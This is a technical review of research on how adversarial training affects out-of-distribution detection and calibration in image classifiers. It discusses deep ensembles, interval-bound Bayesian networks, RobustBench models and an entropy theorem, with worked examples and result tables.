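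Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring detection. They mixed MNIST digits with NotMNIST letters, kept the images whose top probability exceeded a threshold, and measured accuracy on those. Every letter that passes the threshold counts as an error, so the result depends on how letters and digits rank by top probability. They found that deep ensembles did much better than MC-dropout, but did not compare ensembles with and without adversarial training in this experiment.

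They found that ensembles of five networks significantly improved uncertainty estimates in every case, while adversarial training helped only on some datasets and some measures.

### What averaging does on its own

Averaging can raise entropy on unfamiliar images even if every network in the ensemble is overconfident. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, set out the relevant identity for Bayesian networks, and it applies equally to ensembles:

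entropy of the average = average entropy of the networks + disagreement between them

Suppose each of five networks assigns a probability of 0.991 to one class and 0.001 to each of the other nine. Each network's prediction has an entropy of about 0.07, and so does their average prediction if all five choose the same class. If they choose five different classes, those classes get about 0.199 each in the average, and the entropy is 1.64. Networks trained on the same data tend to agree on familiar images, but their training doesn't make them agree on unfamiliar ones.

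In *Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification*, Valdenegro-Toro (2019) measured this effect on one of the dataset pairs from the deep-ensembles study. The networks were trained on SVHN without adversarial training, and CIFAR-10 provided the OOD images. The OOD score was the entropy of the averaged probabilities.

| Networks averaged | AUROC | Mean entropy, SVHN (ID) | Mean entropy, CIFAR-10 (OOD) |
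|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.787 | 0.054 | 0.281 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.112 | 1.325 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.125 | 1.589 |
| 15 | 0.996 | 0.130 | 1.665 |

Averaging five networks without adversarial training brought AUROC to 0.986, so adversarial training could have added at most 0.014, however much it changed the histograms.

The same experiment suggests that results vary widely between single networks. Valdenegro-Toro also tested a kind of ensemble that needs less computation because its members share their early layers. With only one member, both kinds of ensemble are a single complete network, yet one had an AUROC of 0.655 and the other 0.787, probably because of differences between training runs. If so, comparing one standard network with one adversarially trained network on this task would provide little evidence unless the gap were very large.

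Averaging doesn't always help this much. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), averaging four ImageNet networks instead of using one raised the AUROC of the top probability from 0.875 to 0.891 on iNaturalist, and by similar amounts on three other OOD sets. Disagreement between the networks may also not fully explain why ensembles help. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) scored images by disagreement alone. On some OOD sets for ImageNet, this score had an FPR95 30–40% worse than a single network's entropy. They suggest that combining several different detectors improves OOD detection for the same reason that combining classifiers improves classification.

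A clean test of adversarial training would compare two ensembles of the same size, one with it and one without. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019) set up their baselines this way in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, but for regression. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) compares one standard network with an ensemble of 50 adversarially trained ones on medical data and finds that only the ensemble separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Because this comparison changes both the number of networks and how they are trained, averaging might account for all of the difference.

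### Interval bounds in a Bayesian network's likelihood

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set. To classify an image, it draws several sets of weights from this distribution and averages the resulting class probabilities. Training starts from a prior distribution and favours weights with a high likelihood, meaning those that give high probability to the correct labels. Calculating the resulting distribution exactly is infeasible for most networks, so researchers approximate it.

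Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, changed the likelihood so that it also rewards robustness. For a single training image, their version is

robust likelihood = λ · p(x) + (1 − λ) · p_worst(x)

where p(x) is the probability of the correct class on the unaltered image and p_worst(x) is the lowest probability that any permitted perturbation could produce. They set λ to 0.25, so the worst case had three times the weight of the unaltered image.

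The formula averages probabilities before taking the logarithm, while the deep-ensembles recipe adds two logarithmic losses, so the formula penalizes worst-case errors less. If a network assigns probability 1 to the right answer on the unaltered image but almost 0 in the worst case, its loss is only −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. Under the ensemble recipe, the loss would grow without limit as the worst-case probability approached zero.

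Finding p_worst exactly is too hard for a large network, and projected gradient descent may miss the worst perturbation. Wicker and colleagues therefore used interval bound propagation, which computes a value that p_worst cannot fall below:

1. Replace each pixel value with the range from ε below it to ε above it.
2. For each unit in the next layer, compute the lowest and highest output that those ranges allow.
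3. Repeat this layer by layer until every class has a range of possible logits.
4. Take the lowest logit for the correct class and the highest for every other class, and apply softmax.

Suppose a unit has inputs of 0.5 and 0.4 with weights of 2 and −3, and each input can change by up to ε = 0.1. The unit's lowest output is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.7, and its highest is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.3. If the unit then replaces negative values with zero, as is common, the range becomes 0 to 0.3.

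Suppose that at the last step the correct class's logit ranges from 2 to 4, and those of two other classes range from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 1. The bound uses the correct class's lowest logit and the other classes' highest (2, 1 and 1), which gives the correct class a probability of 0.58. If the logits on the unaltered image are 3, 0.5 and 0, the correct class's probability on that image is 0.88. The robust likelihood is then 0.25 × 0.88 + 0.75 × 0.58, or about 0.65.

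This bound is pessimistic, because no single image may produce all the extreme values at once. But if the correct class still scores highest under it, no permitted perturbation can change the prediction. On MNIST, with ε at 0.1, Wicker and colleagues could certify up to 75% of test images this way. Bayesian networks trained with projected gradient descent withstood that attack on about 80% of images, but interval bounds could not certify any of the images.

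Interval training could also lower confidence on every image, familiar or not. The width of each range grows with the size of the weights, so the robust likelihood penalises large weights. Smaller weights tend to produce smaller logits, and hence higher entropy. This mechanism is plausible, but Wicker and colleagues didn't test it.

### Fashion-MNIST and SVHN as unfamiliar images

For the OOD tests on MNIST, Wicker and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units and used Fashion-MNIST as the OOD set. They repeated the comparison with five approximations to the exact Bayesian calculation. One was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which takes a lot of computation but converges to the exact answer if run long enough. In all five cases, interval training made predictions on clothing images less certain, while predictions on digits stayed confident.

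This is better evidence than a rise in OOD entropy alone, because entropy on the ID images apparently did not change. If so, AUROC probably rose too, but Wicker and colleagues published histograms and no ranking measure, so the size of the increase is unknown. If the standard networks already separated most clothing from digits, AUROC had little room to rise.

They also computed what they call a likelihood ratio, the average confidence on OOD images divided by the average confidence on ID images. A ratio of 1 means the network is equally confident about both, and lower is better. Interval training consistently lowered the ratio on Fashion-MNIST, although they show the ratios only in a plot. Unlike OOD entropy, the ratio accounts for any loss of confidence on familiar images. But because it compares averages, it can hide overlap between the two sets. If half the clothing images (OOD) had a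 top probability of 0.99, the other half had 0.31 and every digit (ID) had 0.99, the ratio would look good at 0.66, even though half the clothing would be indistinguishable from the digits.

They describe their entropy measure as the entropy of the posterior predictive distribution, which normally means the entropy of the averaged probabilities. But their formula averages the entropies of the individual networks, so it leaves out disagreement between them. If their code follows the formula, entropy rose because the individual networks became less certain, and the result separates the effect of robust training from that of averaging more clearly than the deep-ensembles study did. The measure would also have left out the standard Bayesian networks' disagreement about clothing, so they might have looked better under the usual definition.

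The CIFAR-10 result is more surprising. Wicker and colleagues used three of the five approximations to train small networks with two convolutional layers, then tested them on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. After standard training, the networks were more confident about house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images, so entropy was generally higher for the CIFAR-10 images, the opposite of what detection requires. Interval training raised entropy for all three approximations but corrected the order for only two, not for SWAG.

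A reversal means that the ranking itself changed, which a general loss of confidence might not cause. However, these networks were very poor to begin with, classifying only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95% for the standard networks of Mądry and colleagues. Their low confidence on so many familiar images left a lot of room for improvement. The result shows that interval training can repair a bad ranking in a weak classifier, but a strong classifier may not have that problem.

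These tests also provide little evidence about ordinary adversarial training. Wicker and colleagues trained Bayesian networks with projected gradient descent too, but their entropy plots compare only interval training with standard training. They varied λ and the perturbation size, but reported the effect on accuracy and robustness, not on OOD entropy.

### Perturbation strength and small grey images

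The two studies used quite different perturbation limits in training, and on colour images both limits were far below the later standard. The table gives the limits on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

| Study | Training images | How it handles the worst case | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakshminarayanan and colleagues | MNIST, SVHN | One gradient step | 0.01 |
| Wicker and colleagues | MNIST | Interval bounds | 0.1 |
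| Wicker and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Interval bounds | 1/255 (0.004) |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Seven gradient steps | 8/255 (0.031) |

The deep-ensembles limit is less than a third of the usual one for CIFAR-10. Training with a single-step attack is a second weakness, though perhaps a minor one here, because the loss is close to linear over such a small distance and extra steps would gain little. The number of steps matters more at larger limits, and Feng and colleagues describe tests that rely on single-step attacks as weak. The gains from adversarial training in deep ensembles may therefore be small because the training was so weak. A network trained at 1% also loses little accuracy or confidence on familiar images, so the study doesn't rule out harm from stronger training.

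Interval training is harder to place on the same scale because, for a given perturbation limit, it guards against a worse case than any real image can produce. On colour images, this restricts it to small perturbations. Feng and colleagues note that certified guarantees in general hold only for perturbations much smaller than those used to test ordinary adversarial training.

The clearest gains in both studies came from networks trained on MNIST, and they may not carry over to photographs. Clothing fills far more of the frame than a pen stroke, so a network could respond differently to it without recognising its shape. Digits also have plain backgrounds and little texture, so they hardly test whether robust training discards fine patterns that a detector needs. Feng and colleagues add that many defences against adversarial attack that worked on MNIST failed on other data. Those defences were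 meant to protect classification, but their failure is a reason for caution about detection too.

The histograms also cover only detection on clean images. Feng and colleagues attacked Bayesian networks that had standard training, using the same two dataset pairs, MNIST with Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with SVHN. Under simple attacks, most of the images the networks rejected were familiar ones. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee protection against attacks on the detector either. In *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (2020), an ensemble of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had an AUROC of 0.500 on OOD images designed to fool it.

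## CIFAR-10 classifiers on MNIST, SVHN and other images

On small colour photographs, the evidence about ordinary adversarial training conflicts with the early histograms. Song and colleagues compared a standard and a robust version of one CIFAR-10 network, and the robust one was much worse at detecting most kinds of unaltered OOD images. Croce and colleagues then tested dozens of robust models from their RobustBench collection. They also found that L-infinity models detected OOD images worse than standard models, but L2 models did about as well as standard ones.

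### One network before and after adversarial training

Song and colleagues trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 both in the standard way and adversarially. The adversarial training used projected gradient descent with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. They took 1,000 OOD images from each of six sources: MNIST digits, photographs from VOC12, photographs from ImageNet, internet photographs they had collected themselves, and two kinds of random noise. They made sure that none of the OOD classes matched a CIFAR-10 class.

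Four of their detectors depend on the classifier:

- ODIN combines the top softmax probability with temperature scaling and a slight nudge to the image, in the direction that raises the network's confidence.
- Network Agnostophobia also relies on the network's confidence, but adds a term to the training loss that rewards high entropy on a set of outlier images.
- Outlier Exposure works in much the same way, again with outlier images in training.
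- The Mahalanobis detector ignores the output probabilities and measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the nearest class.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, give the Mahalanobis distance to class k as

(z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

where z is the image's feature vector, μ_k is the average feature vector of class k, and Σ is a covariance matrix that describes how features vary within classes. The matrix makes a displacement count for more in directions where familiar images vary little. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a displacement of 2 adds 1 to the distance in the first and 16 in the second.

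The table gives FPR95 in percent, with the standard network first and the robust one second.

| Detector | MNIST | VOC12 | ImageNet | Internet photos | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 28.2 → 77.9 | 17.8 → 65.3 | 24.7 → 72.8 | 30.3 → 70.9 | 13.3 → 99.9 | 12.1 → 100.0 |
| Network Agnostophobia | 15.6 → 55.2 | 25.3 → 61.4 | 22.2 → 58.6 | 14.0 → 52.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
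| Outlier Exposure | 18.5 → 71.9 | 23.4 → 68.7 | 31.1 → 68.6 | 24.6 → 57.6 | 0.0 → 93.7 | 0.0 → 99.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 8.9 → 9.4 | 10.8 → 63.5 | 7.3 → 46.0 | 76.5 → 73.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

FPR95 rose in 19 of the 24 comparisons, stayed at zero in four and fell slightly in one. With 1,000 OOD images, the sampling error of each percentage is at most about 1.6 points. The Mahalanobis detector's change on MNIST is small enough to be sampling error, but most of the other increases are far too large.

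A bigger worry is that the tables give only one value per cell, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. Another experiment by Song and colleagues provides a partial check. They kept standard training but replaced the Wide ResNet architecture with a DenseNet, which changed FPR95 on the three sets of photographs by at most 11.3 points for any of the four detectors. Adversarial training raised it by 33 to 48 points for the three detectors based on confidence, so its effect on photographs is probably also larger than the effect of a new random seed.

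The noise results are less trustworthy. With Outlier Exposure, changing the architecture alone raised FPR95 on Gaussian noise from 0.0 to 99.5, a larger increase than adversarial training caused. Noise images seem to fall almost entirely on one side of the detection threshold, so a modest change in the network can move FPR95 from nearly 0 to nearly 100, or back.

Song and colleagues repeated the comparison for ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector with Tiny ImageNet as the training set. Both detectors were already poor on photographs after standard training, so they had little room to get worse. With adversarial training, FPR95 on VOC12 rose from 86.4% to 88.9% for ODIN and from 92.3% to 98.1% for the Mahalanobis detector. But on MNIST, ODIN's FPR95 rose from 0% to 100%.

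### How much of the increase comes from the measure and the detectors

FPR95 may exaggerate the damage, because its threshold has to accept 95% of familiar images, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 4.8% of CIFAR-10 test images after standard training and 12.7% after adversarial training. A detector that rejects 5% of familiar images could, in principle, reject all of the standard network's errors, but with the robust network it would have to accept errors amounting to at least 7.7% of the test set. Since errors tend to have low confidence, accepting them means lowering the threshold and letting in more OOD images. These errors also lower AUROC, but AUROC doesn't depend on a single threshold so close to the least confident images.

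ODIN may also lose some of its advantage because adversarial training makes its nudge less useful. The nudge helps only if the network responds to it differently for familiar and unfamiliar images, and adversarial training teaches the network to respond as little as possible to small changes around familiar images. This can't be the main explanation, because Outlier Exposure doesn't use a nudge and did about as badly.

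These results also don't cleanly isolate the effect of ordinary adversarial training. Two of the four detectors train on outlier images as well, so their robust versions combine two changes to the loss. The ODIN and Mahalanobis results are easier to interpret because those detectors use an already trained network. However, their calibration requires some OOD images, which an operator might not have.

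### Overlap in the feature plots

Song and colleagues attribute the loss to the robust network's features, because familiar and unfamiliar images overlap in their t-SNE plot of its last convolutional layer. The t-SNE algorithm plots each image as a point on a plane and is designed to keep images with similar features close together.

Two groups that overlap in a t-SNE plot may still be easy to separate in the full feature space, which has hundreds of dimensions. The plot also depends on t-SNE's settings. Each network needs its own plot, and the plots don't share a scale, so the widths of their gaps can't be compared directly.

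The Mahalanobis results are better evidence, since that detector measures distance in the features without first flattening them. On VOC12 and ImageNet photographs, its errors rose sharply after adversarial training, which fits the overlap in the plots, but on MNIST they hardly changed. With the robust network, the Mahalanobis detector missed only 9.4% of the digits, while ODIN, which relies on the network's confidence, missed 77.9%. The robust network's features therefore still distinguished digits from CIFAR-10 photographs, even though its confidence no longer separated them well. For digits at least, the problem seems to be mainly in how the network turns its features into class probabilities. The Mahalanobis detector can draw on several layers, though, so the useful information may be in an earlier layer than the one plotted.

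### The gain on attacked images

The same training made attacks less successful. Song and colleagues altered OOD images by up to 8/255 per colour value to make the detector accept the image and the classifier give it a particular wrong label, both at once. The results for ODIN are below, again as the percentage of OOD images accepted.

| OOD images | Standard, clean | Robust, clean | Standard, attacked | Robust, attacked |
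|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2 | 77.9 | 100.0 | 65.6 |
| VOC12 | 17.8 | 65.3 | 100.0 | 46.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 13.3 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 32.0 |

The last column can't show the worst case, because the robust network accepted 99.9% of unaltered noise images but only 32.0% of attacked ones. An attacker who only wanted an image accepted would have done better to leave it unaltered. The same is true of all six OOD sets for both ODIN and Outlier Exposure. This is probably because the attack also pushes images towards a chosen label, which can lower the network's confidence along the way.

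The robust network's vulnerability is at least the larger of the clean and attacked figures. By that measure, adversarial training reduced the share of MNIST images that an attacker could get past ODIN from 100% to no less than 77.9%, and gave no protection on Gaussian noise.

The gain is much clearer for the full attack, in which the image must get past the detector and also receive the attacker's label. With ODIN, adversarial training reduced the success rate from 100% to 3.6% on MNIST and to 21.7% on VOC12. Some of this reduction comes from the classifier resisting the attacker's label, not from better detection. The autoencoder detector shows this because it doesn't use the classifier, so the same detector was tested with both the standard and robust classifiers. With the standard classifier, it accepted 88.2% of attacked VOC12 images, and all of them received the attacker's label. With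 the robust classifier, it accepted 55.6%, and only 27.1% received the label.

These attacks also did not alter familiar images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked familiar images, unfamiliar images and both together, directly targeting the detector's score. With pixel changes limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, almost all the earlier methods they tested did worse than random guessing, including methods designed to be robust.

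### The RobustBench retest

Croce and colleagues tested the finding on a much wider range of models. They used 39 CIFAR-10 models for the L-infinity limit of 8/255 and 17 for the L2 limit of 0.5, counting a standard network for comparison. Different research groups had trained the models, using different architectures and variants of adversarial training. Croce and colleagues used the top probability as the score, without temperature scaling or input perturbation, and measured detection by AUROC. The OOD sets were CIFAR-100, SVHN and the Describable Textures Dataset, which contains photographs of surfaces and patterns.

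Models adversarially trained with L-infinity perturbations generally detected all three kinds of images less well than standard models did. Extra training data improved detection in a standard model but brought no similar improvement in robust ones. Models trained with L2 perturbations did about as well as standard models overall, and one group of models trained partly on outlier images did better.

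This test was broad enough that Song and colleagues' result is unlikely to be an accident of one network or one detector. However, it did not include a matched standard network for each robust one. The robust models ranged from small 18-layer networks to very large ones, some with a different activation function, and many differed from the standard network in several ways besides adversarial training.

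In the retest, the L-infinity models had smoother outputs than a standard network but generally detected OOD images less well. This is also evidence against the idea that smoother outputs are enough to improve detection.

### SVHN and CIFAR-100 in numbers

Croce and colleagues published their AUROC values as charts, but two other papers give exact figures for RobustBench models and similar ones. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) tested an L-infinity ResNet-18 from RobustBench as a side experiment. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), Augustin, Meinke and Hein trained ResNet-50 networks at two L2 limits and also tested the L2 model of Engstrom and colleagues, which is in RobustBench. All AUROC values below use the highest class probability as the score.

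| Network | Training | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.900 |
| ResNet-18 (RobustBench) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 87.4% | 0.900 | 0.827 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 96.2% | 0.968 | 0.916 |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 0.25 | 94.0% | 0.953 | 0.891 |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 0.5 | 90.8% | 0.935 | 0.853 |
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | L2, 0.5 | 90.8% | 0.919 | 0.843 |

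The L-infinity model's AUROC was 0.038 lower than the standard model's on SVHN and 0.073 lower on CIFAR-100. When *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* repeated standard training five times, AUROC on SVHN had a standard deviation of 0.012. The SVHN gap is about three times that, but the comparison includes only one robust network, and we don't know how much its AUROC would vary between training runs. The recipe for the robust network also came from work on training with generated images, so the two networks differed in more than adversarial training.

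The three ResNet-50 networks that Augustin and colleagues trained allow a cleaner comparison because they share an architecture and hyperparameters. Their AUROC fell with each increase in perturbation size on both OOD sets. This seems to conflict with the finding that L2 models are roughly level with standard ones, but much of the difference may come from which standard network is used for comparison. On SVHN, the L2 model with a limit of 0.5 scored 0.935, close to the standard ResNet-18's 0.938 but clearly below the standard ResNet-50's 0.968. The ResNet-50 recipe includes strong data augmentation (random alterations to the training images, such as cutting out patches), which may have helped its standard version. On CIFAR-100, the L2 model scored about 0.05 or 0.06 below both standard networks, so "roughly level" probably overstates how well L2 models do, at least on near-OOD images.

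In every matched or nearly matched pair, detection performance fell about 1.5 to 2 times as much on CIFAR-100 as on SVHN. One would expect this if robust training discards fine detail. A network can lose some detail and still distinguish a house number from a CIFAR-10 photograph, because their overall layouts differ, but it may need the markings to tell a CIFAR-100 leopard from a CIFAR-10 cat.

Results on other images were more mixed. On smoothed noise, adversarial training with L2 limits of 0.25 and 0.5 raised AUROC slightly, from 0.943 to 0.955 and 0.949. On uniform noise, it lowered AUROC from 0.950 to 0.946 and 0.832. The Engstrom model scored 0.461 on uniform noise, so it was slightly more confident about noise than about CIFAR-10 photographs. Its L2 limit was also 0.5, so something else in the training must explain why it scored 0.37 lower than the other network with that limit. Augustin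 and colleagues point to their stronger data augmentation.

Both papers also attacked the OOD images to maximise the network's confidence, without requiring any particular label. This is a better test of the detector than the two-part attack on ODIN. On SVHN, with an L-infinity limit of 0.01, the standard ResNet-18's AUROC fell to 0.003, while the robust one's fell only from 0.900 to 0.840. With an L2 limit of 1.0, AUROC fell to 0 for the standard ResNet-50, to 0.401 for the network trained with a limit of 0.25, and to 0.620 for the one trained with a limit of 0.5. In the ResNet-50 series, more robust training therefore improved detection of attacked OOD images but worsened detection of clean ones.

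### Underconfidence on familiar images

Croce and colleagues also measured how well each model's confidence matched its accuracy on CIFAR-10. They used the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of images in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

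A network that gave every image a confidence of 0.6 and got 90% of them right would have an ECE of 30%. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so they also looked for the temperature that minimised ECE.

Most of the L-infinity models had a best temperature below 1, which means they were underconfident. Their average ECE before rescaling was 21%, compared with 4% for the standard network. The only overconfident models were the standard network and one that Ding and colleagues trained to maximise the distance between images and the decision boundary. Rescaling greatly reduced the difference in ECE between robust and standard models but did not remove it.

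The most extreme model, from Pang and colleagues, had an ECE of 70% and an accuracy of about 85%. If it was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 15%, just above the 10% minimum for ten classes. An output with 0.15 on one class and the rest spread evenly has an entropy of 2.29, close to the maximum of 2.30. Such a network would be appropriately uncertain about OOD images, but almost as uncertain about photographs it classified correctly.

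L2 models were also mostly underconfident, though two were better calibrated than the standard network, one before rescaling and one after. The Engstrom model was the better calibrated one before rescaling, with an ECE of 1.41% against 3.71%. Augustin and colleagues found a best temperature of 1.20 for the same model, which suggests that it was overconfident. They fitted the temperature on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set on which classifiers tend to be less accurate, so the same confidence may be too low for one set of familiar images and too high for another.

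A later calibration study, *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022), compared robust and non-robust versions of the same models. This controlled for architecture, which the RobustBench comparison could not do.

A network can be less confident on OOD images and still be worse at separating them from in-distribution images. Augustin and colleagues calibrated each ResNet-50 network and averaged its top probability over six OOD sets. The average was 62.0% for the standard network and 55.8% for the robust network trained with an L2 limit of 0.5. The robust network's average AUROC was nevertheless lower, at 0.889 against 0.942.

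The robust network's confidence scores for familiar and OOD images overlapped more than the standard network's, even though the averages were about as far apart. A calibrated network's average confidence on familiar images is close to its accuracy, about 96% for the standard network and 91% for the robust one, which puts the difference between the averages at roughly 34 and 35 points. The greater overlap must have had some other cause, such as a wider spread of scores. The robust network was less accurate on familiar images, and its low-confidence predictions on some of them would have fallen among those for OOD images.

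### Possible causes of the loss

Azizmalayeri and colleagues give two reasons why adversarial training alone is not enough for robust OOD detection. It lowers accuracy, which matters for detection, and it includes no out-of-distribution images. Standard training doesn't include them either, so their absence can explain why adversarial training doesn't help, but not why it makes detection on clean images worse.

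Lost accuracy probably explains part of the decline. In the ResNet-50 series, as accuracy fell, so did AUROC on both SVHN and CIFAR-100. But extra data raised the accuracy of many L-infinity models in RobustBench, to as much as 92.2%, and did not improve their detection the way it did for a standard network. This suggests that something besides accuracy also affects detection, although even the most accurate of these models was still below the standard network's 94.8%.

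In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) argue that adversarial images make the loss change more abruptly as the network's parameters change. They say this makes it harder for training to settle on good parameters, which worsens the features that a detector relies on. Their method therefore favours parameters around which the loss stays low. On CIFAR-10, they report an FPR95 14.91% lower than the best earlier defence, averaged over clean images and five kinds of attack. The method also changes the geometry of the features and the attack used in training, so this result supports their explanation only indirectly.

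### Why L2 and L-infinity models might differ

The simplest explanation is that the usual L2 limit is weaker. Each limit allows some changes that the other doesn't, but the L-infinity limit allows a total change more than three times as large.

Engstrom and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 under each limit, so the two can be compared fairly directly. The L2 model classified 90.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and the L-infinity model 87.0%. Under an L-infinity attack of 8/255, their accuracies fell to 29.6% and 49.3% respectively. The L2 model therefore lost less accuracy on unaltered images but gained less resistance to that attack. The results of Augustin and colleagues fit this account, since doubling the L2 limit from 0.25 to 0.5 worsened clean detection on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and two other sets of photographs. If the trend continued, an L2 limit as demanding as the L-infinity limit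 of 8/255 would worsen detection further.

The type of limit on the perturbation may matter as well. An L-infinity attacker can change every pixel by the maximum amount, so the network has to become insensitive to faint patterns across the whole image. Under an L2 limit, a pattern that covers the whole image has to be much weaker. L-infinity training might therefore make the network ignore more of the fine texture that distinguishes one photograph from another. It would be hard to separate this effect from a difference in training strength without training networks under both limits and matching them for accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues tested existing ImageNet networks trained under both limits at several perturbation sizes, which is closer to that design than the CIFAR-10 studies are.

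The L2 RobustBench group is also less than half the size of the other, and three of its models were trained on outlier images, which directly improves detection. Those three models could raise the overall detection performance of such a small group.

### Confidence in place of entropy

Neither Song and colleagues nor Croce and colleagues used predictive entropy as the score. Two of the detectors include entropy in their training loss but still judge test images by the network's confidence. The top probability and entropy usually rank images similarly for standard networks, so entropy would probably give results in the same direction, though their size may differ, especially for a very underconfident network.

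Suppose such a network receives two images. For the first, the logit for "truck" is 0.25 and the other nine are 0. For the second, the six animal classes have logits of 0.2 and the four vehicle classes have logits of 0, so the output favors animals over vehicles but no particular animal. The first image looks more familiar by its higher top probability (0.125 against 0.108), but the second looks more familiar by its lower entropy (2.2979 against 2.2994). These differences are tiny, but AUROC depends only on how the images are ranked.

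If all the logits were ten times as large, the two scores would agree, because the first image would have both the higher top probability (0.58 against 0.15) and the lower entropy (1.62 against 2.04). Underconfidence can therefore make the two scores rank images differently when they would rank them the same way in a more confident network. How often this happens depends on the way robust networks divide probability among the classes below the top one, which the AUROC of the top probability doesn't measure.

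## The entropy of robust CIFAR-10 classifiers on MNIST and on unseen object classes

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) uses predictive entropy as the OOD score for robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. It gives a theoretical reason why adversarial training should raise entropy and reports AUROC values for six robust models. Five of the six detected objects from unseen classes better than MNIST's handwritten digits, although the digits look much less like CIFAR-10 photographs.

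### Why adversarial training should raise entropy

The argument uses two classes, A and B, and an ambiguous image. Suppose the training set contains many copies of this image, of which a share z have the label A and the rest have the label B. If the network gives A a probability of α, the average loss over the copies is

−z log α − (1 − z) log(1 − α)

This is smallest when α = z, so after ideal standard training the network's probability matches the share of labels.

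In adversarial training, an attacker alters each copy to lower the probability of its own label. Let β be the amount of probability the attack removes. The A copies are left with α − β and the B copies with 1 − α − β, so the loss becomes

−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to α is zero, which means that

z / (α − β) = (1 − z) / (1 − α − β)

and therefore

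α = z − β(2z − 1)

For z = 0.95 and β = 0.1, the best α is 0.86. The attack then lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.76 on the A copies and 0.04 on the B copies. If the network had kept α at 0.95, the attack would have cut B's probability from 0.05 to zero on the B copies, making the loss on them infinite. The network achieves a lower loss by reducing its confidence in A, which raises its entropy from about 0.20 to 0.40.

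The same formula can be written as α − ½ = (1 − 2β)(z − ½). Each probability moves a fraction 2β of the way towards ½, or 20% in this example. With two classes, entropy is highest at ½, so this movement can't lower it. Ledda and colleagues conclude that on every training image, the robust network's entropy is at least as high as the standard network's.

### Limits of the theorem

The proof assumes unlimited data, a network that can produce the best output for each image separately, and training that reaches an equilibrium between the network and the attacker. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers only two classes and assumes this equilibrium, and offer the result as a guide for research rather than a complete theory.

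The proof's assumption that β stays fixed while α varies may matter more, and it makes little sense for images that are almost unambiguous. If z is exactly 1, there are no B copies, the second term of the loss disappears, and the best α is 1. If one copy in a thousand has the label B, the formula gives a best α of 0.90 for β = 0.1. The difference is this large only because the attack is assumed to remove 0.1 from B's probability, however small that probability already is. CIFAR-10 gives each training image a single label, and most of its photographs are presumably clear, so the proof is weakest for most of the data.

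With ten classes, the entropy also depends on how the network divides the remaining probability among the other nine. If it gives its top class a probability of 0.86 and one other class 0.14, the entropy is 0.40, as in the two-class example. If it spreads the 0.14 evenly over all nine, the entropy is 0.71.

Even if the theorem held exactly for CIFAR-10, we could not use it to predict AUROC, because it applies only to training images and does not determine how much entropy rises on OOD images.

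Wang and Xiao (2026) explain in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* that when one score replaces another and there are no ties, AUROC changes by the share of ID-OOD pairs that the new score corrects minus the share it newly misranks. They studied adjusting a network's features at test time, not adversarial training, but the rule holds for any two scores on the same images. In their experiments, an adjustment that could only raise each image's familiarity score improved AUROC on held-out ImageNet validation images but lowered it when transferred to other datasets.

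### Entropy on familiar photographs

Ledda and colleagues measured entropy on 8,000 CIFAR-10 test images for 15 robust models from RobustBench, which names each model after the first author of its paper. The distributions differ greatly between models. In four models (Engstrom, Sehwag's ResNet-152 and two by Gowal), most images have low entropy, with a peak near 0.1 and a mean of about 0.6. In four others (Peng, Cui and two by Wang), the entropies spread almost evenly from 0.6 to 1.8. The maximum for ten classes is 2.30.

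The four models with high entropy classify 92.2% to 93.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 87.0% to 88.7% for the four with low entropy, so lower accuracy doesn't explain the high entropy. It mostly reflects underconfidence.

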